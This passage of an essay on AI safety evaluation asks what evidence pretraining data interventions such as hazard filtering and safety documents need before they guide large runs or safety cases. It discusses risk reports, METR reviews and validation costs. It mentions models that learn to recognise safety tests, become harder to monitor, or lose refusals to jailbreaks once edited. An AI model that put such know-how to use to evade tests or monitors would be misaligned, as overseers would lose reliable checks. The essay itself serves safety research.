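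Filtering becomes much weaker when the filter makes more errors. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter missed about half of the hazardous text. Their filtered 800-million-parameter models then reached the loss that an unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in the error rate substantially reduced the slowdown. A stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removed more harmless text, and the model then needed more compute to make up for the missing text.

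Which documents a filter misses may matter as much as how many it misses. *Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on biology text and estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's WMDP-Bio score. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the most influential 10% of tokens, the loss on WMDP-Bio rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

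Rathi and Radford therefore warn that filtering might become more effective up to some model size and then less effective, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They call for tests above 7 billion parameters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, or whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

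### What developers disclose about their own filters

Several developers already filter the data for models far larger than these. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model family, gpt-oss, describes removing harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found the filtering ineffective in this family. Filtering may fail at scale, but a poor classifier or a loose threshold would produce the same result.

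The published details are too sparse to tell these explanations apart. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. A developer could help by publishing the filter's miss rate, the amount of text removed, and hazardous-knowledge scores for models of two or more sizes, each trained with and without filtering.

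## What evidence a safety finding needs before it guides a large run

When a data intervention makes a small model safer, a developer can study it further, add it to the next large run alongside existing safeguards, or rely on it in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use). A mistake does far more damage in a safety case than in a research project, so the developer needs much stronger evidence for a safety case.

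### What developers and evaluators do now

There is no agreed standard for how strong the evidence should be. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from advanced AI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She calls on companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can.

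The closest thing to an established practice is the company risk report with an outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published together with an internal review and one from METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a more detailed argument, claiming among other things that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, without Anthropic knowing, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Evidence about pretraining data would belong in the analysis of training, where Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

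Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so evidence about training will have to support more of the conclusion.

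The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't check, for example, whether a small test repeated its documents as often as the large run did.

Reviewers have since had better access, as *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Reviews can also change the reports. After an earlier one,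 METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Publishing the evidence would help with this problem because, as Cotra points out, other scientists could then judge the evaluators too. Claims about training data can also be checked without METR, because a second developer can repeat the experiment, as OpenAI did with the documents of Tice and colleagues.

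### Requirements for the training runs

These reviews cover whole risk reports and don't specify what evidence a claim about training data needs. The requirements and levels below are a proposal, not a published standard. Each requirement is based on a failure it would have caught or at least made visible.

Researchers should test the intervention at three or more model sizes and report the effect size at each. O'Brien and colleagues' method of tying bad behaviour to an invented word worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion. Anyone who had tested it only at 120 billion would have recommended it for the largest model. Side effects can also depend on scale. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in general ability when they added their comments in midtraining, but only in their larger models. The drop may have been due to chance, and testing a third size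 would help to determine whether it was.

Before the largest run, the researchers should write down which measure they expect to change, by how much, and what result would count as a failure. In OpenAI's seven chat evaluations, aligned documents came out ahead of misaligned ones on one test and behind on another, so a developer who chose a test after seeing the results could have argued for either kind. Even if an intervention has no effect, seven independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time.

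Researchers should repeat the safety documents equally often in small and large runs. Without this control, training on WikiText alone looked best in Zhou and colleagues' short runs, when the best share was actually 15%. Researchers should also tune the learning rate separately for each recipe, because without separate tuning, Wang and colleagues could change which recipe won by slightly changing the learning rate. This includes the baseline without the intervention, since a badly tuned baseline can make an intervention look better than it is.

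The number of seeds should depend on the size of the claimed effect. Tice and colleagues did one run per version, which was enough to detect a 36-point effect but not a 6-point one. Three seeds per recipe is a sensible minimum for a large effect. For an effect close to the variation between seeds, a developer may need dozens, and looking for a stronger intervention may take less compute.

### Requirements for the tests

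Researchers should test each model after the kind of post-training it will actually get, including reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues' charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues note that some developers already spend about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, so a test without it may omit about half of the training compute. The example conversations also matter, since Minder and colleagues' dilemma results depended on conversations written in the same style as the comments.

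Measuring behaviour several times during reinforcement learning helps explain why an intervention's lead shrinks. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on every chat evaluation except blackmail improved during this stage. A lead can therefore shrink because the other models catch up, even if the intervention did no harm and its effect didn't wear off. A single measurement at the end can't distinguish these possibilities.

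Some evaluations should look nothing like the training documents, and some should let the model act as an agent. Two-option questions about AI dilemmas poorly predicted how OpenAI's models behaved in chat and agentic tests. OpenAI has a useful example, an evaluation that uses real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details and chosen because they tend to elicit deception. The tested model writes the next reply, and another model checks its reasoning for signs of deception. Because the conversations come from ordinary users, they contain fewer clues that this is a test.

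Training on documents about AI safety may teach a model to recognise safety tests, and OpenAI adds that it could also make the model harder to monitor. Researchers should therefore compare how often versions trained with and without these documents mention being tested, and check whether monitors still catch bad behaviour in the version trained with them.

Researchers should publish null results. If 20 teams test a useless intervention and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average one team will appear to find a benefit. If only that team publishes, other developers will see a single successful study. OpenAI released its results as "early negative results", described their limitations, and disclosed that the source of the documents was public. If it had kept the results private, most of the published evidence on these documents would have been the success at 6.9 billion parameters.

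### Three levels of evidence

A developer can take some actions before meeting every requirement. The table lists which requirements apply to each of the three decisions. The exact numbers are judgement calls.

| Requirement | Worth further study | Worth adding beside other safeguards | Fit to rely on in a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | One | Three, over a hundredfold range of compute | Also the target model, or one with a tenth of its compute |
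| Prediction | Not needed | Recorded before the largest test | Recorded and correct |
| Repetition and learning rates | Reported | Matched and tuned | Matched and tuned |
| Seeds | One, if the effect is large | At least three | At least three, some of them near the target size |
| Post-training | Any | Includes reinforcement learning | The developer's full process |
| Evaluations | Any | Some unlike the documents, some agentic | Also attempts to undo the effect |
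| Publication | All results, including null ones | All results, including null ones | All results, with outside review of the underlying data |

The middle level applies only if the developer doesn't weaken any other safeguard because of the new one. A team that reduces its monitoring because the model was trained on documents about honest AI is relying on those documents, regardless of what is written in its official safety case.

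The top level should include attempts to undo the effect, because someone may try this after release. Minder and colleagues edited their finished models to suppress the internal direction associated with refusing requests. All versions became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained on the comments lost the most protection. But the versions that had comments throughout training kept their lead on the dilemmas. A developer could therefore use the comments to support a claim about the model's choices, but not a claim that an open-weight model will keep refusing dangerous requests.

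If the intervention comes in midtraining, the developer can test it at full scale by copying the model just before that stage, then finishing training on one copy with the new documents and on another without them. Testing an intervention that runs throughout pretraining at full scale would mean training a frontier model twice, which nobody does, so the table lists a comparison at a tenth of the target's compute as acceptable.

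### Two findings put to the test

Tice and colleagues' finding about aligned documents easily reached the first level, since the effect was large and lasted through one kind of post-training. It didn't reach the second level, because the study used one model size and one seed per version, with no reinforcement learning and no agentic tests. OpenAI ran several of the missing tests, and the benefit mostly didn't appear.

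On this evidence, a developer with a similar reasoning model had little reason to add those documents in that way. The finding still deserved more study, because OpenAI tried only one amount of text and one placement, and Anthropic has since reported better results with different documents. If a developer had added the documents early and kept every other safeguard, they would have wasted some compute and perhaps made the model slightly less capable. In the original study, the documents lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks by at most 4 points. A developer who cited the documents in a safety case would have relied on protection they didn't provide.

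The opposite mistake is to reject an intervention because it has little effect in a small model. The comments of Minder and colleagues gained only about 2 points on the AI-risk dilemmas at 1.7 billion parameters, but 18 points with nine times the compute. A developer who screened ideas at the smaller size and dropped anything that gained less than 5 points would have discarded them.

Looking at related measures is better than lowering the bar to 1 point, which would let many useless interventions through by chance. At the small size, the comments already improved the model's resistance to jailbreaks and its answers about the constitution, so it had clearly learned something from them. Only the test furthest from the training data showed little effect. A developer should test such an intervention on a larger model before deciding whether to use it.

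A reasonable rule is to drop an intervention when no related measure changes at two model sizes at least tenfold apart in compute, unless there is a specific reason to expect a threshold at a larger size. For memorised facts, Gu and colleagues' power law provides such a reason and an estimate of where the threshold lies. The comments have so far reached only the first level, because they have not been tested at a third model size, with repeated seeds, on agentic tasks or with reinforcement learning.

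### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an intervention works in the target model. Let c be the cost of using it, h the harm if the developer uses it and it doesn't work, and L the benefit lost by rejecting an intervention that would have worked. Using it costs c + (1 − p) × h on average, and rejecting it costs p × L. The developer should therefore use it when

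p > (c + h) / (L + h)

All the amounts in the table are assumed, in millions of dollars.

| Decision | Cost of using it (c) | Harm if it fails (h) | Benefit lost by rejecting it (L) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add beside other safeguards | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10% |
| The same, but costlier to use | 10 | 1 | 20 | 52% |
| The same as the first row, but more beneficial | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2% |
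| Rely on it in a safety case | 1 | 500 | 20 | 96% |
| Rely on it, and more beneficial | 1 | 500 | 100 | 84% |

The first and fourth rows can involve the same documents and the same model, and differ only in the harm from a failure. That harm is greater in the fourth row because the developer has no other safeguard against it. Most of the disagreement over how much validation to demand may be about which row applies.

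The same numbers show why one good test isn't enough for a safety case. If a developer starts out 50% confident that an intervention works, and a test passes 90% of interventions that work and 20% of those that don't, a pass raises the probability to 82%. That is more than enough for the first row but not enough for the fourth. A second independent pass raises it to 95%, and a third to 99%. Repeating the same two-option questions with a new seed wouldn't be independent, because a flaw in the questions could produce both passes. An agentic test after reinforcement learning would be much closer to independent.

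A failure on this test would lower the probability that the intervention works to 11%, still just above the 10% needed to add it. Tests on small models are often less sensitive than this. If a small model shows an effect for only half of the interventions that work and for 10% of those that don't, a failure leaves the probability at 36%. A null result from such a test should rarely be enough to reject a cheap and potentially valuable safeguard.

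### The price of validation

The obvious objection to requiring this evidence is that it costs too much. Each 6.9-billion-parameter run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Comparing two recipes with three seeds each would take 120,000 hours. Repeating the comparison at a tenth and a hundredth of the compute would add about 13,000 hours, for a total of roughly $270,000 before reinforcement learning. The DataDecide suite by Magnusson and colleagues took about 820,000 hours, or $1.6 million at the same price, though it compared far more recipes.

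A frontier developer can easily spare the compute for this comparison, but it is a bigger commitment for a smaller developer. The 133,000 hours are about 12% of what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed before post-training. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 440 million hours at the efficiency of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs, so the same comparison would be 0.03% of that total.

This is a large sum for a small research group, but not an impossible one. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the 6.9-billion-parameter study, had about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK's AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026. At $2 per hour, that would pay for nearly two such comparisons. Geodesic described its main constraint as staff rather than compute, and was asking for $450,000 to cover six months of salaries. Groups can also share the expense. Magnusson and colleagues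 released their models and data so that others wouldn't have to train the models again, and anyone can run a new safety test on them.

Validation for a safety case takes a lot of compute, even for a large developer. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, finishing a second copy from midtraining onward would have taken roughly 11 more days on the same chips, mostly for post-training. That is about a fifth of the total training time. A developer who doesn't want to do this can still use the intervention and base the safety case on something else.

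### Access, secrecy and delay

Outside researchers can't meet the higher levels alone, because they don't have a frontier developer's post-training process. Geodesic Research says its work is most likely to fail in one of two ways. Its results might not scale, or, without coordination, changes in how the leading companies train their models could make its findings obsolete. The solution is for outside groups to develop an intervention and release the documents, and for a developer to then test them in its own pipeline and publish the result, as OpenAI did. Companies have also voluntarily let outsiders examine sensitive systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks of AI agents used inside the companies.

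Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones, so readers at least know that they can't fully check the conclusions.

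Cotra replies that companies need to see one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share privately, so they learn mostly from one another's publications. A developer testing a data intervention could publish much of the useful evidence without revealing the rest of its data recipe. This evidence includes the effect at each model size, the number of passes over the documents, and the results before and after reinforcement learning. If even that is too sensitive, an outside reviewer could check the figures and report whether they support the claim.

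The objection about delay is the strongest. A cheap measure that might prevent serious harm shouldn't wait a year for perfect evidence. In the first row of the cost table, a 10% chance of working was enough to justify the measure. A developer in a hurry can add a promising intervention before it reaches the second level, keep all other safeguards in place and run the missing tests at the same time. This is easier in midtraining, which OpenAI chose partly because interventions there are easier to make safe to adopt than changes to pretraining.

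But a cheap measure can still do harm. If documents about AI safety make a model better at recognizing tests, adding them could weaken every later evaluation, including those that support the other safeguards. The harm from a failure would then far exceed the $1 million in the first row. If it were $20 million and the other numbers stayed the same, the probability needed would rise from 10% to 53%. Checks for test recognition and for problems with monitoring should therefore come before the large run, even when other tests have to wait.
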